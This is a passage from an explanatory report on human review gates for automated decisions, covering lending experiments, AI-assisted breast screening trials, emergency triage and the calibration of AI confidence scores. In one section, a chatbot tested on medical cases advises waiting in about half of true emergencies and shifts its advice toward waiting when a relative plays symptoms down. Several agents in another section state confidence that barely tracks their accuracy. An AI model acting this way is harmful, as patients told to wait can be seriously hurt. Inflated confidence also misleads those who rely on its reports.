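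A high automated share is no evidence that a lender's forecasts are accurate. Returns on past loans are more useful evidence, because a lender sets its target return using the defaults it expects. In a filing for June 2026, Upstart forecast that its personal loans, excluding small-dollar loans, would earn less than their targets for five quarters of lending: the four from April 2023 to March 2024 and the last quarter of 2024. Errors that affect whole quarters suggest that the model misjudged conditions common to many borrowers. Underwriters reading individual files might not have noticed the problem either.

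### People against software in car loans

The largest experiment on automated underwriting took place at one of the ten biggest American car lenders. In 2013 the company introduced software that could make lending decisions without an underwriter. It then randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or to its human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

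Profit averaged 26.4% on loans that people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points more on loans that the software underwrote, a relative increase of about a tenth. The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default. Their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms, which implies that nearly a quarter of the borrowers on human-underwritten loans defaulted. This was high-risk lending, so the results may not apply to a bank whose customers rarely default.

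These are averages per loan made, so they leave out the profit that either side lost by refusing sound borrowers. A lender can also reduce its default rate by lending less. Still, applications were assigned at random, so easier applications don't explain the software's better results.

Part of the explanation is that car dealers collect offers from several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the business may offer too low a rate. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Just below that limit, underwriters could still offer a competitive rate, and the loans they made there went to riskier borrowers. The software's lead in profit rose to 7.5 points in that range, and after three years its loans there had a default rate 8 points lower than the human-underwritten ones.

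Paying staff by volume can have a similar effect. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an experiment in which a bank rewarded loan officers for the amount they lent. The officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers' applications looked no worse. A lender that refers doubtful applications to staff paid this way is likely to approve too many.

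The other explanation, loan complexity, directly affects how a gate should be designed. Jansen and colleagues measured each loan's complexity by the expected size of the error in predicting whether it would default. This is close to the model certainty that separated the two applicants at 8%. The software's lead grew with complexity but barely changed with the probability of default. Its lead was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 among the quarter with the highest. The final version of *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that people's performance fell sharply on difficult ones.

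People therefore came closest to matching the software on the easy cases, which a gate would not send them. However, the experiment compared people and software each working alone. An underwriter who sees the model's estimate and only has to decide whether to depart from it might do better.

### Lenders with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested that arrangement with suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the service gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the limit when they had private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, although many could already depart from it to some extent. The study followed the results for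 two months after the first adjusted decisions.

The lenders with the slider used it, and the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. Their total lending did not change noticeably. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Late payments then fell by 13% more than in the control group, so on average the adjustments contained useful information.

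The improvement came from one group of borrowers, private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. The lenders probably had information about the least visible companies that the model lacked, such as how a customer had behaved in past dealings. Lenders with the slider did worse than the model when many suppliers were competing for a customer.

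That last result may not have been a mistake. The lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, and a supplier might reasonably accept some late payments to win more sales. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so it did not take sales into account. But a 68% effect is surprisingly large when total credit hardly changed, and the order data came partly from customers' own projections. The experiment was also short, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. The experiment is therefore better evidence that private information can help than of how much it would help on a five-year loan.

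### Officers who overrule the model

From 2021 to mid-2023, a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province let a model decide every application alone. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model rejected more applicants than the lender wanted. The lender hired loan officers to make the final decisions. Each officer reads the model's report, which draws on over 20,000 variables and in some cases uses language models, and then talks to the applicant for about half an hour.

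Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers lent larger amounts than the model recommended, for longer, and at an average interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%.

The officers' changes in the study reduced profit by an estimated average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The typical change had almost no effect, and 52% of the changes increased profit. The average was negative because the worst changes lost far more than the best ones gained. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme results, the largest loss was 27% of the amount lent and the largest gain was 11%. A lender that reviewed only a sample of ordinary changes could easily miss the few that caused most of the losses.

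This estimate mainly compares the size, price and length of loans. It does not show whether the officers were right to overrule the model's refusals, because the study calculates the model's profit on those loans as if the company had lent on the terms the model suggested. Following the model would have meant making no loan. The estimate also leaves out applications that the officers refused, including any that the model would have approved.

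The study is more informative about when officers do well. Their contribution to profit was about 0.9 percentage points higher when their notes recorded that the borrower's family would help to repay, a fact the model did not have. It was about 1 point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same home town, and 1.4 points lower when the borrower also had loans elsewhere. Decisions made in the half hour before dinner were about 0.4 points worse. These are correlations, but they fit the car-loan results, in which incentives and complexity hurt human performance.

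In July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of past loans. In the second half of the year, information from the interviews helped more, and the harm associated with home-town ties was no longer statistically detectable. Better incentives can make officers less inclined to approve loans as favours. But losses on complex applications grew, perhaps because officers were now trying to weigh more facts than they could handle.

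Instructions to loan officers may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, officers encouraged to evaluate the model's recommendation critically made more accurate and fairer decisions than officers encouraged to accept it, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### Does judgement help most near the cut-off?

Referral bands are based on the assumption that underwriters add most value to applications near the cut-off. The worked example supports this, but only for an underwriter who is equally skilled at every score. Good information is worth most near the cut-off because even a little of it can change the decision there. If the underwriter in the example caught 20% of future defaulters instead of 40%, a review would lose about £5 even at the cut-off, so no referral band would be worthwhile.

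None of these experiments directly tested a referral band by assigning applications within it at random. The car-loan results offer a hint, though, because the software's advantage over people hardly varied with the probability of default. This gives no sign that people did as well as the software at the scores where a band would be. People's performance depended more on how hard the outcome was to predict.

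The trade-credit experiment seems to show the opposite, because people helped most with the borrowers about whom the least was known. The results may differ because borrowers can be hard to predict for different reasons. A car buyer with a low score and heavy debts has a complicated file, and an underwriter may learn little beyond it, while a supplier may speak to a small customer every week. People seem to help when they have information the model lacks, and to do worse when they have to combine the same information themselves.

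Evidence from American mortgages fits this explanation. Jiang, Lee and Maingi compared applications handled by local loan officers with those handled from a distance. Local handling raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for house purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The extra approvals did not lead to more defaults. Lenders did not assign applications at random, so some of the difference may come from the applicants. But an officer who knows the local employers and housing market could plausibly recognise a sound borrower whom a distant officer would refuse.

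A lender could therefore refer applications based on what is missing from the file, and use the default estimate to check that the missing information could change the decision. It would send the newcomer at 8% to an underwriter with a specific request, such as obtaining a foreign credit report, but would not refer the applicant with the long history. Lenders may have other reasons to keep underwriters, and Khoei examines whether underwriters protect a lender when a shock such as the pandemic makes its model unreliable.

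The result also depends on who reviews the application. Wang (2014) studied a lender that assigned applications to its loan officers at random, and found that one officer approved larger loans than another at every level of credit quality. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which considers flagging uncertain credit predictions for a human lender, cites evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. A few human lenders can recognise when the model has too little data, and they make more accurate and fairer decisions than the model does. No one has found a reliable way to identify those people in advance.

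## How well do gates work in clinical and emergency triage?

Hospitals run further tests on the patients they flag, so they discover most false alarms within weeks, but a patient they wrongly send home may not come back for a year. Lenders have the opposite problem, because they rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

How dangerous this is depends on what the gate does. Triage can mean ordering a queue so that urgent cases get attention sooner, deciding how many people read a case, or clearing a case so that nobody reads it.

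Suppose the software gives a low score to a scan that shows a tumour. If the software only orders the queue, a radiologist still sees the scan, perhaps a day late. If it uses the score to set the number of readers, one radiologist sees the scan instead of two and may well find the tumour. If it clears low-scoring scans, no radiologist sees the scan, and the tumour goes undetected until the patient has symptoms or returns for the next screening. The stroke software described earlier orders a queue, while AutoPap cleared slides.

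Researchers have tested gates most thoroughly in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and colleagues discuss the scan if either radiologist is suspicious. If the suspicion remains, the programme calls the woman back for more tests. This is known as "recall", and is unrelated to the recall figures that platforms report. Screening finds cancer in about six women per 1,000. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Counting interval cancers is the closest that screening programmes come to counting missed cases.

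### Letting confident results stand

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a gate they called decision referral. The software gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1, and only scans that score in the review band go to a radiologist. In the simulation, the software's other verdicts, normal or suspicious, were final.

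The test used old scans from the German screening programme. These are the results at two sites whose scans the software had never seen:

| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women not flagged | Scans cleared as normal by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gate, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Gate, fewer scans cleared and more flagged | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
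| Gate, more scans cleared and fewer flagged | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

When the software decided every case, it did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but in its main setting the gate did better than either the software or the radiologist alone. Most of the software's mistakes were on scans with mid-range scores, which the gate sent to a person. At the main setting's lower threshold, the software missed about 3% of the cancers in the data used to choose that threshold. It more than made up for this at the upper threshold by flagging cancers that a single radiologist had missed.

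The comparison is with one radiologist, though, and German screening uses two. Every cancer in the data was also one that screening had found, so "87.2% caught" means 87.2% of the cancers that the two readers found between them. A cancer that both readers missed did not count against anybody. (Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employs several of its authors.)

The share of cancers caught depends heavily on which cancers are counted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service and followed the women for 39 months. Of the cancers found by the end of that period, the first reader had caught 43.7% and the software 54.1%. British women are screened less often than German women, so the figures are not directly comparable. But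 much of the drop from 87% to 44% probably comes from including cancers that nobody saw at the time, some of which were too small to see.

### A normal tag and a safety net

Vara's software then went into everyday use in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists who used it could see the tag but still had to read the scan.

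For the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, the software gave no warning until the radiologist had reached a verdict. If the verdict was "normal", an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Holding back the warning lets the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the software's.

Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times and called back 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of the cancers in this group. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how many rejections were mistakes.

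Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). These figures depend heavily on adjustment for how radiologists used the software. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use it, and some read the normal-tagged scans with it and then switched to another program for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, and the software group had more women called back (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4).

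Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks on the adjustment. In one, they looked for a difference where the software could not have made any, and found 0.8%. This small difference is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias is still possible. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, so some of these women may have been treated for a disease that would never have harmed them.

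### One reader or two

Researchers in a Swedish trial called MASAI assigned women at random, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing. They enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the software group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without software.

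*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The programme called back 2.1% of women in the software group and 1.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the software group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The design could not have cut readings by much more than half, because at least one radiologist still reads every scan.

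*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women over two years in the software group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial aimed to show that the software group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and it succeeded, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the counts were 82 and 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

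Those counts also complicate the trial's other main result. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the software group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the software group. Some of those are tumours that the control group will discover at a later screening, and finding them early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, but both kinds count as successes in the 80.5%. If most of the extra cancers were found early, the control group should have correspondingly more at its next screening.

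MASAI is the strongest evidence that a score can be used safely to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan. It gives no direct evidence on whether any scans can safely go unread by a radiologist. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

### Clearing scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested clearing more directly. It applied two methods in parallel to each of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan as usual. In the other, the Transpara software cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every scan also had an ordinary double reading, no woman was cleared by the software alone, and the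 ordinary reading could reveal cancers on scans that the software had cleared.

The table compares the three trials. Each pair of results gives the software method first and standard reading second.

| | Germany (PRAIM) | Sweden (MASAI) | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 | 31,301 |
| Comparison | Radiologists chose when to use the software | Random assignment | Both methods on every woman |
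| Readers of low-risk scans under the software method | Two | One | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women called back | 3.7% and 3.8% | 2.1% and 1.9% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Change in reading workload | Not directly measured | 44% lower | 64% lower |

In Spain, the software method found more cancers with about a third of the reading, but it called back 15% more women, or about seven more for each extra cancer found. With that increase, it failed the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, but according to the trial's abstract it did not.) The increases in detection and call-backs came from conventional digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, both hardly changed, and the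 workload still fell by about two thirds.

Clearing a scan cannot find a cancer, so radiologists must have found the extra cancers with the software's help on the scans they did read. A programme could use that help and still have radiologists read every scan. Measuring any harm from clearing itself requires comparing software support with and without clearing.

Using data from PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, down from 17.6%. Call-backs would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 57% less to read.

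The loss is small because radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 normal-tagged scans across both groups, about one in 5,800. Two radiologists read each scan, averaging 39 seconds per reading, so finding each cancer took roughly 125 hours of their time. They also called back 3,067 women based on these scans, so 67 women without cancer had further tests for each one with it. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to spend those hours elsewhere.

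But 45 is a minimum, because it excludes any cancer that the software tagged as normal and the radiologists also missed. Radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 normal-tagged scans when they could see the tag, and one per 4,300 when they could not. The groups differed in other ways and the numbers are small, so the gap may mean nothing, or the tag may have made radiologists less alert. If it did, the estimate of how many cancers clearing would miss is too low, since it relies on those radiologists to find the software's mistakes.

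*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers among women who had previously had breast surgery or still had a marker clip from a biopsy. The software had given a low score to eight of the 18 earlier scans and a high score to only one. A gate that cleared low scores would have cleared those eight, but radiologists had read them and not found the cancers either. These cases show that a low score and a radiologist's reading can both be wrong about the same scan, but they do not show that clearing scans is worse than having a radiologist read them.

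### Where programmes put the clearing threshold

Under the cost formulas for a perfect reader, reading a group of scans with one cancer in 5,800 is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 5,800 times as bad as the cost of one scan's readings. People who run screening programmes seem reluctant to specify such a number.

Some researchers instead choose the threshold based on workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a 2023 simulation that cleared every scan scoring 3 or less because that would remove about half of the scans. A threshold chosen this way may be safe, but it doesn't account for how harmful a missed cancer is.

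A Norwegian team tested a stricter cutoff on 30,724 tomosynthesis scans. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). At six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer for every 6,200 women screened.

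The error rate can also change when the definition of a positive case changes. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software could have cleared 489 of 990 scans. It missed or underrated 29 that doctors had classed as needing attention, a miss rate of 14%. When the researchers applied newer European criteria, all 29 counted as negative, although the software's output was the same. The software missed none of the lung cancers treated during the study.

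Clearing also becomes riskier as disease becomes more common. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that clears normal chest X-rays, cites prevalences from 1% to 20%. If software misses 3% of abnormal X-rays and clears 60% of normal ones, about one in 2,000 cleared X-rays is abnormal at a prevalence of 1%, compared with one in 81 at 20%. A hospital therefore cannot expect a threshold used in a screening clinic to be as safe for its own patients.

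England is moving more cautiously. Its £10 million EDITH trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial tests software in place of the second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026), so one radiologist will still read every scan. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

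### Learning from past cases when to defer

The gates in these trials used thresholds on the software's score that did not account for how well radiologists do on cases with each score. Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC, a system that does account for clinicians' performance. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Unlike the joint training described earlier, CoDoC does not change the diagnostic software. It needs only the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case.

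As an invented example, suppose the past cases include 400 women with cancer and 20,000 without, and the software flags scans that score above a cut-off. Eight women with cancer and 200 healthy women scored just below it. Radiologists caught 6 of the 8 cancers and wrongly called back 10 of the 200 healthy women. Deferring to radiologists on these scans would catch 6 cancers that the software would miss, which raises sensitivity (the share of all 400 cancers caught) by 1.5 percentage points. It would also add 10 false alarms, which lowers specificity (the share of all 20,000 healthy women not flagged) by 0.05 points. If the hospital gives the two measures equal weight, it should defer.

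At the lowest scores there might be 2 women with cancer, of whom radiologists caught one, and 10,000 healthy women, of whom they called back 200. Deferring these cases to a radiologist gains 0.25 points of sensitivity but loses a point of specificity, so the software should keep them. Above the cut-off, a radiologist can spare healthy women a call-back but may dismiss a real cancer. CoDoC calculates the net benefit of deferring at every score and defers wherever it is positive. The hospital can change the weights on sensitivity and specificity if it cares more about missed cancers.

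Thresholds are hard to set because real data contain few cancers. The team fitted CoDoC for British screening on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 had cancer. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds do equally well on past cases, but some of them will do badly on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts by letting each case also count a little towards nearby scores, so one unusual scan cannot move a threshold very far.

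Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on 25,856 British women. Ordinary double reading, with a third opinion where needed, caught 67.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of healthy women. When CoDoC selected which scans went through that process, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and the number of human readings fell by about two thirds. The team calculated that this meant 25% fewer false alarms. This was a simulation on old cases, so nobody has shown that radiologists would perform as well if they saw only the scans CoDoC sent them.

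The team also tested CoDoC on five commercial products that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC cut false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the product's score could have produced a significant improvement, so a hospital using either one would probably gain little from even a carefully designed gate.

### Nurses in the emergency department

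Most emergency departments sort patients with a five-level scale that a nurse applies in a few minutes. In the Emergency Severity Index, which is standard in the United States, the nurse first assigns level 1 to patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, then level 2 to those who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused or in severe distress. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will use, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Before assigning level 3, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs and can move the patient up to level 2 if the signs look dangerous.

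The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, uses a separate flowchart for each kind of complaint. The nurse checks for signs in order from most to least alarming, and the first one that applies determines the patient's colour and target waiting time, from immediate attention for red to four hours for blue.

Both scales order a queue, so a patient at any level should eventually see a clinician. Neither produces a confidence score. A nurse who is guessing that a patient is level 3 writes down the same number as a nurse who is sure, so the department cannot tell from the number which patients deserve a second look. The check on vital signs is a stakes rule, like the red flags in the early warning score.

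Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, compared the urgency levels nurses assigned with the care patients then received in 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Nurses put 28.9% of patients at too urgent a level (over-triage) and 3.3% at a level that was not urgent enough (under-triage). Of the patients who needed treatment to stabilise them, nurses put only 66% in the top two levels. As in the example of the thousand posts, errors that affect a small share of all cases can affect a large share of the serious ones.

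Across the 21 departments, the 3.3% rate comes to between four and five under-triaged patients a day per department. Nurses could not have avoided some of these cases, because the researchers judged each triage level by what happened later, and patients can get worse after triage. Still, the figures give a realistic standard for software. Software that under-triaged 2% of patients would alarm many people but might still be an improvement.

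Some American hospitals have tried software that helps nurses make triage decisions. One product, TriageGO, estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and suggests a triage level that the nurse can accept or change. After three emergency departments introduced it, nurses identified more of the patients who later needed critical care. The hospitals compared the periods before and after the introduction instead of assigning patients at random, so changes in staffing or the mix of patients may explain part of the improvement.

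*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three programs that check emergency head scans for bleeding in or around the brain, using 3,902 scans. The researchers re-examined the 385 scans on which any radiologist or program had raised a concern, and confirmed 176 bleeds. The first radiologist had missed 24 that at least one program flagged. The second radiologist caught 16 of those, leaving eight that only software had found. These programs work well as an extra reader. The study is weaker evidence for using them to clear scans, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that the radiologists and all three programs had called negative, so any bleed they all missed went uncounted.

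### Chatbots that tell people to wait

Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need to go to hospital. When a chatbot advises someone to wait, it has in effect cleared them without review by a clinician, and no hospital has a record of the case.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested it on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 52% of its answers about true emergencies, it recommended care less urgent than the emergency department. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. When a relative played down the symptoms in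 a borderline case, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards waiting.

Moderators and lenders face a similar pattern. A textbook stroke is easy for the same reason that a known video is easy, and the failures were in cases where the patient still seemed fairly well. The 52% should not be read as a rate for real users, because the cases were chosen to be difficult, only a minority were emergencies, and a chatbot could not ask follow-up questions, as it might with a real patient.

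Users can also introduce errors. Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain ten medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Chatbots given the full description chose the right course of action 56% of the time on their own. People who consulted the same chatbots chose it less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and did not always follow good advice. Testing a chatbot only on complete descriptions therefore misses part of the risk.

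The Oxford study used models from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model that Mount Sinai tested. Newer models probably do better on the written cases, but it is less clear that they do better with frightened people who mention a key symptom, such as chest pain, last.

### Few misses, found late

Under-triage is rare because serious illness is rare and most seriously ill people look seriously ill. This rarity also makes a failing gate hard to notice. Suppose a screening programme clears 20,000 scans a year, and one in 5,800 contains a cancer that a radiologist would have found. The programme would miss three or four such cancers a year on average. If the software deteriorated and the rate doubled, the average would rise to about seven, but seven missed cancers in a single year could also be due to chance.

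Staff also get far more feedback about over-triage than under-triage. A doctor who finds an over-triaged patient sitting up and chatting knows within minutes that the nurse was too cautious. An under-triaged patient may give up waiting, go to another hospital the next day or die at home, and the nurse may never hear of it. Because most of the mistakes that come to light are false alarms, both staff and software could gradually become less cautious than they should be.

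The delay is even longer in screening. Among the 18 interval cancers in women with earlier surgery or clips, the median time from the clear scan to diagnosis was 239 days. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. A programme that started clearing scans with a badly placed threshold could use it for years before the missed cancers showed up in its figures.

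## Does the confidence score pick out the errors?

Until its missed cancers come to light, a screening programme relies on the confidence score to send doubtful scans to a radiologist. Platforms and lenders rely on their scores in the same way, since nobody checks most of the decisions their software makes alone. Several studies from 2026 tested such scores on hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers. Most scores were of some use in identifying wrong decisions, but how useful they were varied greatly from one task to the next, even for the same model.

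### Where the number comes from

Suppose a model sorts posts into harmless, insulting and threatening, and gives one post probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the top answer, 0.50. Another is the margin between the top two answers, here 0.05. A second post with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has the same top probability but a margin of 0.25, so a gate that uses margins would send the first post for review before the second. With only two classes, both scores put cases in the same order, because the margin is always twice the top probability minus one. *BiArbiter* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin to decide when a small model should pass a choice to a larger one.

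An operator can also give the same case to several models, or to one model several times, and count how many answers match. If four out of five match, the score is 0.8. This works even when a supplier hides its model's probabilities, but five answers cost about five times as much as one, and when models make the same mistake, the wrong answer gets a high score.

Sometimes an operator has little choice but to use the confidence that a language model states. Anthropic, for example, does not report the probabilities its models assign to their output (*JEV versus LLMs*, 2026). The same paper cites 2023 tests of GPT-4 and other models of the time, in which stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers.

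Finally, the operator can train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. Its inputs can include all of the scores above. Training it requires past cases with known answers, which the other methods need only for testing.

### A good average can hide a bad top band

Researchers usually summarise calibration in a single number, the calibration error. They sort decisions into bands by score, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more decisions. Here is an invented model that does well on this measure:

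| Confidence score | Decisions | Average confidence | Share right | Errors expected | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.70 up to 0.95 | 400 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 60 | 44 |
| Below 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 148 | 148 |

Overall, average confidence equals accuracy. The calibration error is only 0.032, within the range of 0.030 to 0.043 that Peng and colleagues report for their trained model. But if the gate lets this model act alone at 0.95 or above, the operator expects 8 errors and gets 24. Confidence and accuracy differ by four percentage points in each of the top two bands, and when the expected error rate is only 2%, an extra four points triples the number of errors.

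Suppose an error costs as much as 30 reviews and the reviewers are perfect. If the scores were accurate, reviewing the top band would take 400 reviews and prevent errors costing as much as 240, so the gate skips it. Those errors actually cost as much as 720 reviews, so reviewing the whole band would have saved the cost of 320.

Overconfidence does the most damage at the highest scores, where it can also be largest. A score of 0.98 can be far too high but at most two percentage points too low. An operator therefore has to check accuracy in the top score band directly, which takes many labelled cases because errors there should be rare.

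### Stated confidence that hardly moves

*READY or Not* tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent could answer yes or no, or reply that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to state its confidence as a percentage. The table pools all 16 agents' answers on half of the cases.

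| Agent's answer | Share right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 86% | 89% |
| No | 66% | 89% |
| Not enough data | 54% | 84% |
| Medically ambiguous | 34% | 80% |

Accuracy fell by 52 points from the top row to the bottom, but confidence fell by only 10. An operator who checked only the "yes" answers would conclude that the scores were nearly calibrated. With a threshold of 80%, that operator could then accept many "ambiguous" verdicts, which were wrong two-thirds of the time.

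Within each of the four types of answer, confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, but only a little better than chance. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from 0.61 to 0.67. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Even the best agents got about 16% of cases wrong in the half where they were most confident.

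Some agents also used too few distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five across all its reports, and the Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases. A threshold can't separate cases that share a score, so the gate has to accept all of them or review all of them. The study tested whether each threshold would make the agent and its reviewers together right at least 76% of the time, assuming the reviewers were right on 90% of the cases they saw. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only threshold that passed sent every case to review. At a target of 80%, the same was true of the other two Gemini models.

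A gate depends more on how well confidence ranks cases by their risk of error than on small differences in accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but reaching the 76% target meant reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet's. Sonnet's confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so an operator that picks the most accurate model could easily end up with a worse gate.

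The researchers also tried a cruder rule that sent every "not enough data" and "ambiguous" answer to a person, whatever the confidence, and applied a threshold to the rest. They expected this to waste reviews, but it needed slightly fewer on average, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. The type of answer therefore helped predict errors beyond what the stated confidence could. A platform could similarly set a separate threshold for each policy, since a score of 0.90 may be much more reliable for nudity than for hate speech.

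### A second model that predicts the errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to find the mistakes that language models make when moderating content. The main test used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Seven language models, released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether each text broke a given policy. They could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not settle the case.

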